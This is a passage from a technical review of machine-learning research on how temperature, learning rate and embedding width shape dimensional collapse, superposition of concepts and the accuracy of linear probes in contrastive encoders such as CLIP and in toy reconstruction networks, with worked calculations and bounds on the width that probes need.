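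*Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025) found that high temperature also reduces rank in ordinary classifiers, which are trained on labels rather than matched pairs. Rank here is the number of singular values above a threshold in the matrix of logits, the scores that enter the softmax. For a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, the rank fell from 99 to 72 when training started with small logits, which is equivalent to a high temperature. For a ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet, it fell from 947 to 128. It stayed at 9 on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

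The proposed explanation resembles the one for stacked layers. At a high temperature, the classifier initially gives every class nearly the same probability, and it can reduce its loss only by making the logits larger. The logits grow fastest when the strongest directions of successive layers align, because their strengths then multiply. A few directions come to dominate the representation, and because a layer's gradient cannot have a higher rank than its inputs, it is hard for the weaker directions to catch up. Measurements during training showed this sequence. The low rank need not harm classification, since two dimensions are enough in principle to give any number of classes distinct probability patterns.

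Masarczyk and colleagues leave contrastive losses to future work. The effect may be weaker in CLIP because CLIP rescales its embeddings to length one, so larger weights in the final layer cannot increase the similarities. CLIP can instead sharpen its predictions by lowering its learned temperature. The earlier layers could still collapse in the way described.

*Breaking the Geometric Bottleneck* (2026) gives evidence in the other direction. It trained a small convolutional network to imitate the CIFAR-100 embeddings of DINOv2, a large image encoder trained without labels. The loss was the cosine distance to DINOv2's embedding plus a supervised contrastive loss with weight 0.5. Effective rank here is the exponential of the entropy of the covariance spectrum.

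| Temperature | Effective rank | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16.2 | 24.0% |
| 0.1 | 20.0 | 25.8% |
| 0.2 | 22.5 | 27.2% |
| 0.5 | 23.2 | 29.2% |
| 0.7 | 26.2 | 31.7% |
| 1.0 | 31.8 | 33.9% |
| No contrastive term | 54.5 | 40.7% |

*Means over three runs per setting.*

According to the paper, a low temperature squeezes the 100 classes into too few dimensions. The last row suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the contrastive term does the damage and raising the temperature weakens that term. Its gradient contains a factor of 1/τ, but its weight in the total loss stayed at one half, so raising the temperature from 0.05 to 1.0 weakened it relative to the imitation term by up to a factor of 20. Both measures moved towards their values without any contrastive term, which is consistent with this explanation. A sweep that multiplied the contrastive term by τ would help separate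 the two explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

The accuracy differences between neighbouring temperatures in the table may not be reliable. A separate set of runs with the same network size and τ = 0.1 gave 28.4% accuracy instead of 25.8%, a larger gap than those differences. The overall rise of ten points across the sweep is much larger than this discrepancy.

The studies also differ in what they count as a match and in what they measure.

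| Study | Training signal | Measured on | Effect of a higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Liu | InfoNCE, copies of one image | Embeddings | Less even spread |
| Chen and colleagues | InfoNCE, copies of one image | Probes on the encoder's output | Small digit lost sooner |
| Robinson and colleagues | InfoNCE, copies of one image | Probes on the encoder's output | Colour better, shape and texture worse |
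| Masarczyk and colleagues | Class labels | Logits | Lower rank in most networks |
| *Breaking the Geometric Bottleneck* | Imitation plus same-class matches | Embeddings of the small network | Higher rank and accuracy |

Experiments support some of the possible explanations. Robinson and colleagues reproduced their trade-off by changing only the hardness of the negatives. Masarczyk and colleagues obtained similar changes in rank by altering the initial size of the logits in other ways. In the 2026 paper, effective rank stayed near 22 and accuracy near 28.6% as the network grew from 0.5 million to 8 million parameters, which ruled out network size as the limit.

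None of these studies ran the same temperature sweep with both same-image and same-class matches, so the choice of matches remains an untested explanation. They also did not compare layers within one sweep, which matters because the projection head can keep an encoder's output from collapsing while the layer after it loses dimensions. The experiments with same-image matches are the better guide to CLIP, since each image normally has one caption and there is no separate imitation loss.

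The 2026 paper also changes how one should read the spectra of Jing and colleagues, because it shows that a collapsed spectrum can accompany better class information than a fuller one. When a model was trained to imitate CLIP on CIFAR-10, adding InfoNCE raised the effective rank from 16.8 to 40.8 but lowered probe accuracy from 72.2% to 54.2%. The leading dimensions separated the classes only a third as well as before, and the additional ones barely separated them. Adding a supervised contrastive term instead reduced the rank to 8.0 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 71.7%. The probes tested only the classes, so other properties of the images might have become easier to read in the higher-rank embeddings.

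### Learning rate as another cause

Sweeping the temperature at a fixed learning rate also changes the size of the training steps, because the InfoNCE gradient scales with 1/τ. Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón (2025) showed in *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* that overly large steps can cause collapse on their own.

They first proved that the gradient vanishes when all embeddings lie on one line through the origin. The loss depends only on the embeddings' directions, so the gradient can only rotate an embedding, and other embeddings on the same line contribute no perpendicular component that would rotate it. This arrangement is not a minimum if the vectors can move freely. In the four-concept example, giving even a small share of the length to a second concept lowers the loss. Training would therefore normally move away from the line after a small disturbance,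 but a large step can carry the embeddings onto it.

In their simulation, Li and colleagues placed 50 points at random in 50 dimensions and applied gradient descent on InfoNCE at τ = 0.1. The points spread out over many dimensions at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1, but collapsed onto a line at a learning rate of 1. Their mean moved far during training, which suggests the points overshot together as they pushed away from one another.

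Li and colleagues also derived a range of learning rates for which one step cannot lengthen the mean embedding. The range is centred on τ/2, and its width depends on the number of negatives and the lengths of the embeddings before rescaling. With many negatives and a shortest length of one, the range at τ = 0.1 is about 0.025 to 0.075. It comes from an upper bound that is loose for small steps. For example, a learning rate of zero leaves the mean unchanged, but the bound allows it to double. The lower end is therefore not a real threshold for collapse, although they describe the range as critical. Exceeding the upper end does not make collapse certain either, because being within the range is only a sufficient condition for the mean not to lengthen.

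Because the suitable learning rate is proportional to τ, a rate that works at one temperature may still be too large at a lower one. A learning rate of 0.05 is at the centre of the range for τ = 0.1 but ten times the central value for τ = 0.01. These numbers apply to freely moving vectors under plain gradient descent, and optimizers such as Adam partly compensate for larger gradients.

Li and colleagues also trained wide ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with learning rates from 0.1 to 10. At 10, the accuracy of the standard contrastive methods fell sharply. Adding a loss term that pulled labelled examples towards perpendicular class directions made the drop much smaller. Li and colleagues reported accuracy but not effective rank for these runs, so the results show that training failed at high learning rates, but not that the embeddings had collapsed onto a line.

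## Training experiments: when small models let concepts share dimensions

The experiments so far show encoders dropping concepts, but none shows a network keeping more concepts than it has dimensions. The standard demonstration that a network can do this comes from Elhage and colleagues, who trained a much simpler network to reconstruct its input rather than to compare examples.

### The reconstruction toy model

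Each input is a list *x* of *k* numbers, one per concept. With probability *p* a concept is active and its number is a random strength between 0 and 1. Otherwise the number is zero. The network compresses the list to *d* numbers and expands it again with the same weights:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$$

The column $W_i$ is the direction that stores concept *i*, *b* is a list of learned offsets, and the ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimizes the average of

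$$\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets the cost of an error on concept *i*.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the *d* most important concepts in perpendicular directions and drops the others, however rare the concepts are. Its loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

The left sum shrinks as the network stores more concepts at full length, and the right sum grows when their directions overlap. In a linear network, overlapping directions to fit an extra concept always raises the right sum by at least as much as it lowers the left. The ReLU removes some of the error from overlap. When only one concept is active, any concept in an opposing direction gets a negative reading, which the ReLU sets to zero.

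Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all concepts were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was active 20% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 10%, it stored all five, as a pentagon.

In a pentagon of unit arrows, a single concept active at full strength gives a reading of 1 along its own arrow, 0.31 along the two neighbouring arrows and −0.81 along the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a negative offset can remove the 0.31 readings. For example, arrows of squared length 1.447 with an offset of −0.447 recover a full-strength concept exactly. The same offset reduces a concept of strength 0.5 to 0.28 and erases anything weaker than 0.31, so the network represents extra concepts but makes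 errors on weakly active ones.

The smallest case, with two concepts and one dimension, shows why the switch is abrupt. Let the concepts have importance 1 and *I*, with *I* at most 1. If the network keeps only the more important one, it pays the weighted variance of the other, *I*(*p*/3 − *p*²/4). If it stores them as +1 and −1 on the same line, it makes no error unless both are active. Then both readings are off by the smaller of the two strengths, which costs *p*²(1 + *I*)/6 on average. Sharing the dimension is therefore better when

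$$p<\frac{4I}{2+5I}$$

A concept as important as the others is worth storing only if concepts are active less than 57% of the time. If it is a tenth as important, the threshold is 16%. At the threshold, the best weights jump directly from one arrangement to the other. Elhage and colleagues found the same sharp boundary in trained networks.

The pattern held for 20 concepts in 5 dimensions and 80 concepts in 20 dimensions. A replication in *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found 16 or 17 stored concepts in 5 dimensions and 41 to 46 in 20 dimensions, although it used only one random seed.

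### No overlap, partial and full representation

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same network with 10,000 equally important concepts, of which 50 were active on average, and varied the width. They distinguish three outcomes:

- **No superposition.** The network gives *d* concepts a dimension each and drops the rest.
- **Partial representation.** It stores more than *d* concepts in overlapping directions, but others still get almost no direction at all.
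- **Full representation.** Every concept has a direction of appreciable length.

With concepts this rare, the arrangement without superposition is never the best. For example, the network can add a second concept opposite one it already stores. Each is active in 0.5% of examples, with strengths between 0 and 2 in this version of the model. By the paper's formulas, adding the second concept removes an error of 0.0066 and causes one of 0.000033, about 200 times smaller.

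The trained networks represented only some of the 10,000 concepts at small widths and all of them at large widths. The result at small widths is more surprising, because the concepts were statistically identical and the network still stored some and dropped others. A narrow model can therefore drop some concepts while making others share dimensions.

The width at which the last concepts gain a direction follows from comparing two costs. Dropping a concept costs about (4/3)*s*/*k*, whatever the width. Storing it exposes it to interference from the other active concepts, which costs about

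$$\frac{2s^2}{3dk}\log\frac{k}{s}$$

once every concept has a direction. The interference falls as the width grows, and the two costs become comparable when *d* is of the order of *s* log(*k*/*s*). The formula assumes that *s* is much larger than 1 and much smaller than *k*. Starting from 50 active concepts out of 10,000, doubling the number of active concepts raises the critical width by 74%, but doubling the total number raises it by only 13%. In this model, then, how many concepts each example contains matters far more than how many exist.

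When some concepts were more frequent than others, the network stored the frequent ones first and gave them more space. In these cases, the network had to be wider to represent every concept fully.

Training settings can matter as much as the data. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained nearly the same network with 1,000 concepts and widths *d* from 10 to 100, and varied the weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step. Strong decay left about *d* concepts with directions of their own. With weak decay, or with a term that pulled every direction towards length one, the network kept almost all concepts, with overlapping directions. This resembles the result of Xue and colleagues in the previous section, where a preference for small weights determined which concepts a contrastive encoder dropped.

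### Changing the toy model's objective

These results depend on a loss that penalizes every wrong output, including false readings of absent concepts. If the loss counted only the error on the active concept, and only one concept were active at a time, unit vectors in a plane would achieve zero loss for any number of concepts, without a ReLU. This is because each concept's reading along its own vector is exactly its strength. The false readings along neighbouring vectors are nearly as large but don't add to this loss. This task is much easier than the original, and a reader who didn't already know which concept was active would struggle to identify it from the readings.

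In *Bound by semanticity*, Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025) trained a small ReLU network on similarity judgments instead of reconstruction. The network receives two items and a probe, and must pick the item closer to the probe. This training arranged the features differently than reconstruction does.

Their theory explains why judging similarity and recognizing items favour different amounts of overlap. Suppose a model must choose which of two items is closer to a probe, but registers items as similar only if they lie within some radius of each other. Let *b* be the chance that a random item falls within that radius of the probe. If exactly one of the two items does, the model chooses correctly, and otherwise it guesses. Its accuracy is therefore ½ + *b*(1 − *b*), which peaks at 75% when *b* is one half. If the probe is identical to one of the items, the model has to guess only when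 the other item is also within the radius, so its accuracy is 1 − *b*/2. Recognition is therefore best when nothing overlaps, while similarity judgments need a good deal of overlap. Nurisso and colleagues compare the radius to a softmax temperature, where a lower temperature corresponds to a smaller radius.

Liu and colleagues argue that replacing squared error with cross-entropy, the type of loss from which InfoNCE is built, does not change how the loss scales with width. Their argument covers only the size of the loss, not whether models trained with each loss would store the same concepts in the same way. Guo and colleagues list other losses as untested.

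### What a contrastive loss changes

InfoNCE has no target for individual concepts, so an encoder can reach a low loss without giving red or square a direction. Robinson and colleagues proved that it can even do so while suppressing a feature entirely.

Rescaling to length one also matters. Suppose five present-or-absent concepts are represented by the pentagon's arrows, and each example contains one or two of them. The sum of two arrows that are not neighbours points along the arrow between them, with length 0.62. In the reconstruction network, this sum differs from the middle concept alone, which has length 1, but rescaling makes the two embeddings identical. The 15 possible examples then occupy only ten points, and at low temperature the loss is −2.25 instead of the −2.71 that 15 distinct points would give. A contrastive encoder can reach the lower value only if it does not simply add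 the arrows.

Distinct points are easy to find even in few dimensions. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) optimized the embeddings of 1,000 image-caption pairs directly in eight dimensions, without encoders. This is close to the 1,024 combinations in the earlier example of ten two-valued concepts. The loss, in its summed form, fell to 0.0014, compared with 6.9 for collapsed embeddings. The experiment shows that gradient descent can separate this many pairs in eight dimensions, but it doesn't show how an encoder would arrange them, because the vectors represented no concepts.

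Encoding a rare concept lowers the loss less than encoding a common one under both objectives, and the difference is larger for reconstruction. If a contrastive encoder keeps all combinations of independent concepts distinct at low temperature, a concept with frequency *p* lowers the loss by its entropy, −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). At a frequency of 5% this is 0.20 nats, or 29% of its value at 50%. In the reconstruction model, a concept active 5% of the time lowers the loss by only 15% as much as one active half the time. This comparison is a calculation that no experiment has tested.

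Training may also stop before it uses all the available dimensions. *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) considers a limiting form of InfoNCE with many negatives. It proves that, under a condition on curvature, an optimal arrangement in few dimensions becomes a saddle point or a local minimum when placed in a wider space. The paper says that the loss at such points is nearly the lowest possible, which would make them hard to leave. But the size of the gap depends on temperature and width. In the earlier figures, the loss at τ = 0.1 is almost one nat higher for a circle than for a sphere.

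Some conclusions from the toy model should carry over to contrastive models. If a contrastive model stores concepts as overlapping directions, they interfere in the same way whichever loss produced them, and they interfere less when few concepts are active. The critical width and the order in which concepts disappear are less certain to carry over, because both result from the toy model's squared-error loss. Experiments are needed to determine whether contrastive models give concepts directions at all.

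### Captions that name only some attributes

Schrodi and colleagues built the MAD dataset for such experiments from images of handwritten digits. Each image shows a digit with five attributes: colour, size, stroke thickness, swelling and fractures. These six concepts have 26 values in total. The captions always name the digit but may leave out attributes, while the images stay the same. The models are small versions of CLIP with six layers in each encoder.

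As the captions named more attributes, the models classified digits and attributes more accurately, and their embeddings became less biased towards the digit. Schrodi and colleagues measure this bias by comparing how much a shared digit raises the similarity of two image embeddings with how much a shared attribute does. A positive value means the shared digit raises similarity more.

In one set of runs they varied both the captions and the width.

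| Attributes named per caption, on average | Bias at width 12 | Bias at width 15 | Bias at width 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 2.7 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 3.9 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 5 (all) | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

*The averages in the left column follow from the word frequencies that Schrodi and colleagues report.*

Naming more attributes in the captions reduced the bias at every embedding width. Wider embeddings had less bias when captions were sparse but more when captions were complete. Some bias remained even when captions named every attribute. An embedding that gave all six concepts equal shares of its length and spaced their values evenly would score about −0.04.

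The bias was largest in the top row, even though every word there was equally common across the dataset. It depended on how reliably captions named a concept when it was visible. In another experiment, Schrodi and colleagues trained five models, each with a different concept always in the caption, and each model became biased towards that concept. Their explanation is that the image doesn't determine which attributes its caption will mention, so the image encoder gives less of the embedding to those that captions often omit. The earlier calculation for unreliable captions likewise gave a small share of the length to a concept that captions often got wrong.

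Incomplete captions also produced a modality gap, meaning that image and caption embeddings occupied different regions of the space. Schrodi and colleagues trained CLIP on CC12M, a set of 12 million web images with captions, and then continued training with only a quarter of each caption. The gap grew much more when they froze the temperature than when the model could adjust it, while the uncertainty of the model's predictions ended up similar. A temperature sweep can therefore move the two sets of embeddings relative to each other as well as change how many dimensions each set uses.

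It is not clear whether the widths in this dataset are large enough. Linear probes for six concepts need at least six dimensions. Each concept takes exactly one value, which removes one dimension per concept, so giving all 26 values otherwise independent directions would need 20. At width 18, some of these directions must overlap or be missing.

Mahajan, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *TEVI*, show that a model of width 18 can still keep the values readable. They trained CLIP on MAD with captions that named the digit and three random attributes. They used the caption embeddings of the 26 single words as the fixed directions of a sparse autoencoder and trained only its encoder. The activation for "swelling" separated swollen digits from the others almost perfectly. Zeroing the three thickness activations reduced thickness accuracy to near chance and barely changed accuracy on the other five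 concepts. This is the closest example here to superposition in a contrastive image-text model, but it is mild, with about 20 independent directions in 18 dimensions. Mahajan and colleagues did not vary the width to find where the values stop being readable.

### Telling a red square and blue circle from a blue square and red circle

If an embedding is just a sum of concept directions, it also can't represent which concepts belong together in an image with two objects, even though it includes every concept. A red square with a blue circle gives the same sum as a blue square with a red circle.

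Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, trained pairs of encoders on scenes with one or two objects. They varied the number of concepts per object, the number of values per concept and the share of all possible objects that appeared in training. Each encoder was a transformer with about 20 million parameters. The width was 512, and the models learned their temperature. The scenes were lists of symbols, but a later test on rendered images of squares gave similar results, even with noise and overlapping objects.

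Every test object combined values in a way that never appeared in training. Uselis and colleagues counted concept recognition as correct if every value present in a scene scored higher than every absent one. For object recognition, the real objects had to score higher than false ones made by swapping their values.

Concept recognition generalized with little training coverage. Object recognition stayed near the level of a plain sum until coverage was high enough, and then became almost perfect:

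- With 400 possible objects, it took about 50% coverage, or 200 objects.
- With 2,500, it took about 30%, or 750 objects.
- With 125,000, accuracy rose from below chance at 30% coverage to near perfect at 40%, or 50,000 objects.

To see how the successful models combined concepts, Uselis and colleagues tried to predict scene embeddings from the concept values. A sum of one vector per value predicted which concepts were present but not which belonged to the same object. Adding coordinate-by-coordinate products of the concept vectors recovered these pairings too. For example, suppose that in one coordinate red and square are +1, and blue and circle are −1. A red square and a blue circle each have a product of +1, for a total of 2. Swapping the colours changes the total to −2, although the sum of the four values is zero in both cases.

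Across about 500 models, a formula with products tended to give better predictions for the models that were better at recognizing new objects. This correlation was somewhat weaker for the largest set of objects. It fits the spectral theory described earlier, in which the product of colour and shape is a separate component that takes up its own dimension.

In the larger settings, there were far too many objects for each to have its own perpendicular direction, so the models had to reuse structure across objects. But they had more than enough dimensions to keep the concepts from overlapping, since by the earlier bound even fixed scores for three concepts with 50 values each need only 148. Repeating the experiment with widths between 3 and 148 would test superposition more directly.

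The training signal also differed from CLIP's. Each query described either a single concept value or a whole object, and some mismatched queries described objects with swapped values. The loss therefore rewarded the models for identifying each part of the scene. A CLIP caption describes the scene as a whole, so these models' success doesn't show that ordinary captions would produce readable concepts.

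### Sums of objects in CLIP

Uselis and colleagues also analysed OpenAI's CLIP. They estimated a vector for each object by averaging the embeddings of all scenes containing it, and rebuilt each two-object scene as the sum of its objects' vectors. For captions, the sums explained 90% of the variance. For three sets of rendered images, they explained 75% to 78%, or 77% to 84% with separate averages for each object position. But an untrained network reached 47% on captions and on one of the image sets, so training accounts for only part of this structure.

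Subtracting these averages shows what each part contributes to linear probes.

| Subtracted from the embedding | Concepts, captions | Objects, captions | Concepts, images | Objects, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| Concept averages | 6% | 99% | 5% | 85% |
| Object averages | 5% | 4% | 2% | 1% |

*Probe accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/32.*

After the concept averages were removed, probes could no longer read individual concepts but still recognized most objects. CLIP's embeddings therefore contain information about combinations of concepts that a sum of the concepts doesn't capture. This information can also be used to edit embeddings. In one set of images, subtracting one object's vector and adding another's always gave an embedding whose nearest neighbour was the intended scene, as long as the scene's two objects shared no values. When they shared one, such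 as the colour red, the nearest neighbour was right only 38% of the time. Uselis and colleagues suggest that this is because the overlapping parts interfere with each other.

CLIP seems to lack a general rule for building these object vectors from concepts. Small networks that predicted scene embeddings from concept values worked well for the models trained from scratch. For CLIP, even wide networks recognized at most 17% of new objects in images and 21% in captions, although they got at least 97% of concepts right. The formula with products did no better. An embedding can be close to a sum of object vectors even if those vectors don't follow a general rule. Uselis and colleagues argue that the lack of such a rule makes it hard for CLIP's image and text encoders to produce matching embeddings for new combinations.

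### No joint sweep of width, temperature and concepts

Each existing contrastive experiment covers only part of the range, and none appears to vary width, temperature and the number of designed concepts together.

| Study | Varied | Held fixed or not swept |
|---|---|---|
| Schrodi and colleagues, on MAD | Caption content; widths 12, 15 and 18 | Six concepts with 26 values; no temperature sweep |
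| Mahajan and colleagues, on MAD | Settings of the sparse autoencoder | Width 18; 26 values |
| Uselis and colleagues | Concepts, values and training coverage | Width 512; temperature learned |
| *Breaking the Geometric Bottleneck* | Temperatures from 0.05 to 1 | Width; 100 image classes; no designed concepts |
| *Soft Contrastive Learning* | Widths from 3 to 12; two losses | All other settings |

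The last study, *Soft Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Discovery of Phases of Matter* (2026), trained encoders on simulated physical systems. At width three, the ordinary contrastive loss produced embeddings that lay almost exactly in a plane, while a softer version of the loss kept a small but consistent third direction. Reducing the width to two made the embeddings of two of the physical configurations overlap, so a clustering algorithm could no longer reliably separate them.

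## Reading concepts with linear probes: bounds and worked numbers

Most of the training experiments above used linear probes to judge which concepts an encoder had kept. A probe can fail because the encoder dropped the concept, or because other concepts interfere with reading it.

### Suppressed and overlapping concepts

If an encoder has dropped size, and size is independent of colour and shape in the data, no probe can predict size better than chance. More training examples or a nonlinear probe will not help, and neither will showing fewer objects or properties at once.

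If the encoder instead stores size along a direction that overlaps with others, a probe can read it well when few other concepts are active, but the probe's error grows as more become active. An experimenter could distinguish the two cases by testing the same probe on examples with one, two, five and ten active concepts. Accuracy for a suppressed concept should stay at chance, while accuracy for an overlapping one should start high and fall. A later section covers probe accuracy on crowded scenes from CLEVR, a set of rendered images of simple objects.

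### Interference from four other concepts

Let each concept have a random direction $a_i$ of length one, and let the embedding *z* be the sum of the directions of the active concepts. The simplest probe reads the embedding along the concept's own direction:

$$a_i\cdot z \;=\; x_i+\sum_{\text{other active } j} a_i\cdot a_j$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and the sum is the interference. The dot product of two random unit vectors in *d* dimensions has mean zero and variance 1/*d*. With four other concepts active, the interference therefore has standard deviation √(4/*d*).

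At *d* = 64, the standard deviation of the interference is 0.25. A threshold of ½, halfway between absent and present, is then two standard deviations from either value. If the interference is approximately normal, the probe errs about 2.3% of the time. If the embeddings collapse to 16 dimensions and the directions are random within them, the standard deviation rises to 0.5. This holds even if the nominal width is still 64, because the unused dimensions don't reduce interference. The threshold is then only one standard deviation from either value, and the error rate is about 16%.

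The normal approximation works because the interference is a sum of several small independent terms. The interference has slightly lighter tails than a normal distribution, but correcting for this changes the error by less than 0.2 percentage points in this example. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, tested a similar approximation at widths from 64 to 512, with 40,000 simulated examples per setting. The approximation closely matched the measured failure rates when failures were rare.

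| Dimensions used | 2 others active | 4 others active | 8 others active | 16 others active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.9% | 15.9% | 24.0% | 30.9% |
| 64 | 0.2% | 2.3% | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| 256 | under 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.2% | 2.3% |

*Error of the simple readout with a threshold of ½, from the normal approximation.*

The error of a single reading depends only on the ratio of other active concepts to dimensions, so if the number of other active concepts doubles, the width must double to keep the error the same. The total number of concepts does not affect this error.

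A concept stored more weakly than the others is also more affected by interference. Giving its direction length ½ while the others have length 1 halves the gap between the probe's outputs when the concept is absent and when it is present. At *d* = 64 the error is then 16%, the same as after a collapse to 16 dimensions. In the earlier example of unreliable captions, a short direction was harmless only because no other concept overlapped with it.

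Even with an error rate of a few percent, most of the concepts that probes detect can be false alarms. Suppose there are 1,000 concepts, of which five are active in each example, and the embedding width is 64. An absent concept gets interference from all five active concepts, rather than the four that interfere with an active one, and is wrongly detected 3.7% of the time. The probes then detect about 37 absent concepts along with the five active ones. Their accuracy is 96% and their balanced accuracy is 97%, but only about one detection in eight is correct. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reduces the false alarms to about two per example, but misses a fifth of the active concepts.

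CLIP rescales embeddings to length one, which makes the right threshold depend on how many concepts are active. Vompa points out that rescaling shrinks signal and interference equally, so it does not change whether some threshold separates the active concepts in a given example. With *s* concepts active, a present concept's reading is about 1/√*s*, while an absent concept's reading has a standard deviation of 1/√*d* regardless of *s*. At width 64, a threshold of 0.22 suits examples with five active concepts. With twenty active, a present concept's reading is also about 0.22, so the probe misses roughly half of them. These figures come from the same random-direction model, not from measurements of CLIP.

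### What a trained probe can improve

A trained probe can read along a direction other than the concept's own. Suppose red points along (1, 0) and square along (0.5, 0.87), 60 degrees away. Reading along the red direction gives a false signal of 0.5 whenever a square is present. The weights (1, −0.58) give 1 for red and 0 for square, so they remove the interference. A probe can remove interference in this way for any number of concepts up to the number of dimensions, if their directions are linearly independent.

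At width 64, trained probes could therefore read 40 such concepts without error if there were no noise, even though the simple readout is wrong 2.3% of the time when four other concepts are active. If the embeddings collapse to 16 dimensions, the 40 directions cannot be linearly independent, so no set of probes can remove all the interference.

An uneven spectrum does less damage than a true collapse. If the directions average to zero but favour some dimensions, the mean squared overlap between two of them is 1/*r* instead of 1/*d*, where *r* is the participation ratio of the directions. For independent, equally common concepts, this equals the effective rank of the embeddings before rescaling. Suppose every direction has half its squared length in the same four of 64 dimensions and half in the other 60. The effective rank is then 15, and the simple readout errs about 17% of the time when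 four other concepts are active. A probe that ignores the four crowded dimensions loses half the signal but removes most of the interference, which lowers the error to 2.6%, so effective rank alone does not determine how well a trained probe performs.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, describe a more extreme case. They add one common vector to every concept's direction and a different common vector to every probe. If these vectors have suitable lengths, any two concept directions have a cosine of about 0.9, but each has a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own probe. The readings stay accurate if the width is large enough, because each probe is nearly perpendicular to all the other concepts' directions. In a contrastive model, using a concept's average embedding as its probe could therefore fail when a trained probe would work.

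Training helps less when concepts far outnumber dimensions and their directions are evenly spread. Shi and colleagues show that for uncorrelated concepts with equal variance, the best linear readout then has a squared error *k*/*d* times smaller than the simple one. It does this by multiplying every reading by *d*/*k*, which does not change which examples score highest, so a probe that only compares its reading with a threshold gains nothing. Their bound also implies that linear readouts explain at most *d*/*k* of the variance, averaged over concepts. For 1,000 concepts in 64 dimensions this is 6.4%, which is consistent with the many false alarms above.

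### When probes must work for every set of active concepts

The calculations so far assume that the other active concepts are chosen at random. Garg and colleagues ask how wide the embedding must be for the readings to be accurate for every selection. Each example has at most *s* of *k* concepts active, with strengths between −1 and 1, and the embedding is the sum of the active concepts' directions, each multiplied by that concept's strength. Each concept has one fixed linear probe, which must read the concept's strength to within ε. They allow the directions and probes to be optimized together.

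Up to constant factors, a width of

$$\frac{s^2\log k}{\epsilon^2}$$

is enough. For a fixed ε, the width must also be at least of the order of

$$\frac{s^2}{\log s}\,\log\frac{k}{s}$$

provided that ε exceeds √5 *s*^(3/2)/√*k*. The required width therefore grows almost with the square of the number of active concepts, but only with the logarithm of the total number. By the earlier region count, data in which every combination occurs instead need one dimension per concept.

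The upper bound on the required width comes from using random directions. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/*s*, then *s* active concepts cannot produce interference above ε, even if all their contributions have the same sign. Random directions satisfy this condition once the width is on the order of *s*² log *k*/ε².

The lower bound must also cover probes that differ from the concept directions. The argument runs as follows:

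1. Put the dot product of every probe with every concept direction into a *k* × *k* matrix. Its rank is at most *d*, and its diagonal entries are close to 1.
2. A matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If *d* is too small, every sufficiently large group of concepts therefore contains a pair whose entry exceeds ε/*s* in size.
3. By Turán's theorem, a result about how many connections a network needs to avoid large unconnected groups, some probe must have such large entries for at least 2*s* other concepts.
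4. At least *s* of these entries have the same sign. Activating those *s* concepts produces interference above ε, so the probe fails.

Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to yes-or-no concepts read with a threshold. Adding an offset and an increasing activation function such as a ReLU doesn't improve the scaling, because the result can't be better than thresholding the same linear reading. They leave open the case where the embedding is not a sum of concept directions, so the theorem does not directly cover the nonlinear packing that a contrastive encoder might use.

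A nonlinear decoder needs much less width. It requires the concept directions as input, and can then search for the concept strengths that reproduce the embedding and have the smallest sum of absolute values. By classical results on compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, a width of order *s* log(*k*/*s*) is enough to recover every sparse example exactly.

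Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the gap with a million concepts, 100 of them active. Leaving out unknown constants, the formulas give about 920 dimensions for sparse decoding and about 20,000 for linear probes. These numbers show how the formulas scale, but they are not proven requirements. The lower bound on reading strengths is no help here, because it would apply only to errors above 2.2, and always answering zero never gives an error above 1. The upper bound is no more helpful. For ε = ½ and a 99% chance that random directions work, its explicit constant gives 2.6 million dimensions, which is more than one per concept.

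For yes-or-no concepts, replacing the approximate rank inequality in the four-step argument with an exact one gives a minimum of about 2,000 dimensions with these numbers. The proven range for linear probes therefore runs from about 2,000 dimensions to a million, where every concept can have its own dimension.

### When probes must work for a typical set

The requirement is strict because it must hold even for the worst possible set of active concepts. Among a million random directions, the 100 that overlap most with a given direction each have an overlap of about 4/√*d* with it, so together they can produce interference of 400/√*d*. A typical set of 100 produces only about 10/√*d*, because positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel.

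Vompa gives a guarantee for the typical case. Without noise, all *k* readings of an example are within ε of the true strengths with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$d\;\ge\;\frac{2s}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

The width now grows in proportion to *s* instead of almost as *s*². In the proof, the probability that the interference in one reading exceeds ε is at most $2e^{-d\epsilon^2/(2s)}$, and summing this bound over all *k* concepts gives the formula. For a million concepts with 100 active, ε = ½ and δ = 1%, the required width is about 15,300 dimensions.

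The guarantee assumes that the concept directions are independent and uniformly random. The active set and the strengths must be chosen independently of the directions, and each strength must be at most 1 in absolute value. The probability is over the draw of the directions, so a given embedding may still fail on some active sets. Trained encoders can violate all of these assumptions, for instance by giving similar directions to concepts that often occur together. The paper later applies sparse autoencoders to CLIP but does not test whether CLIP's concept directions are random.

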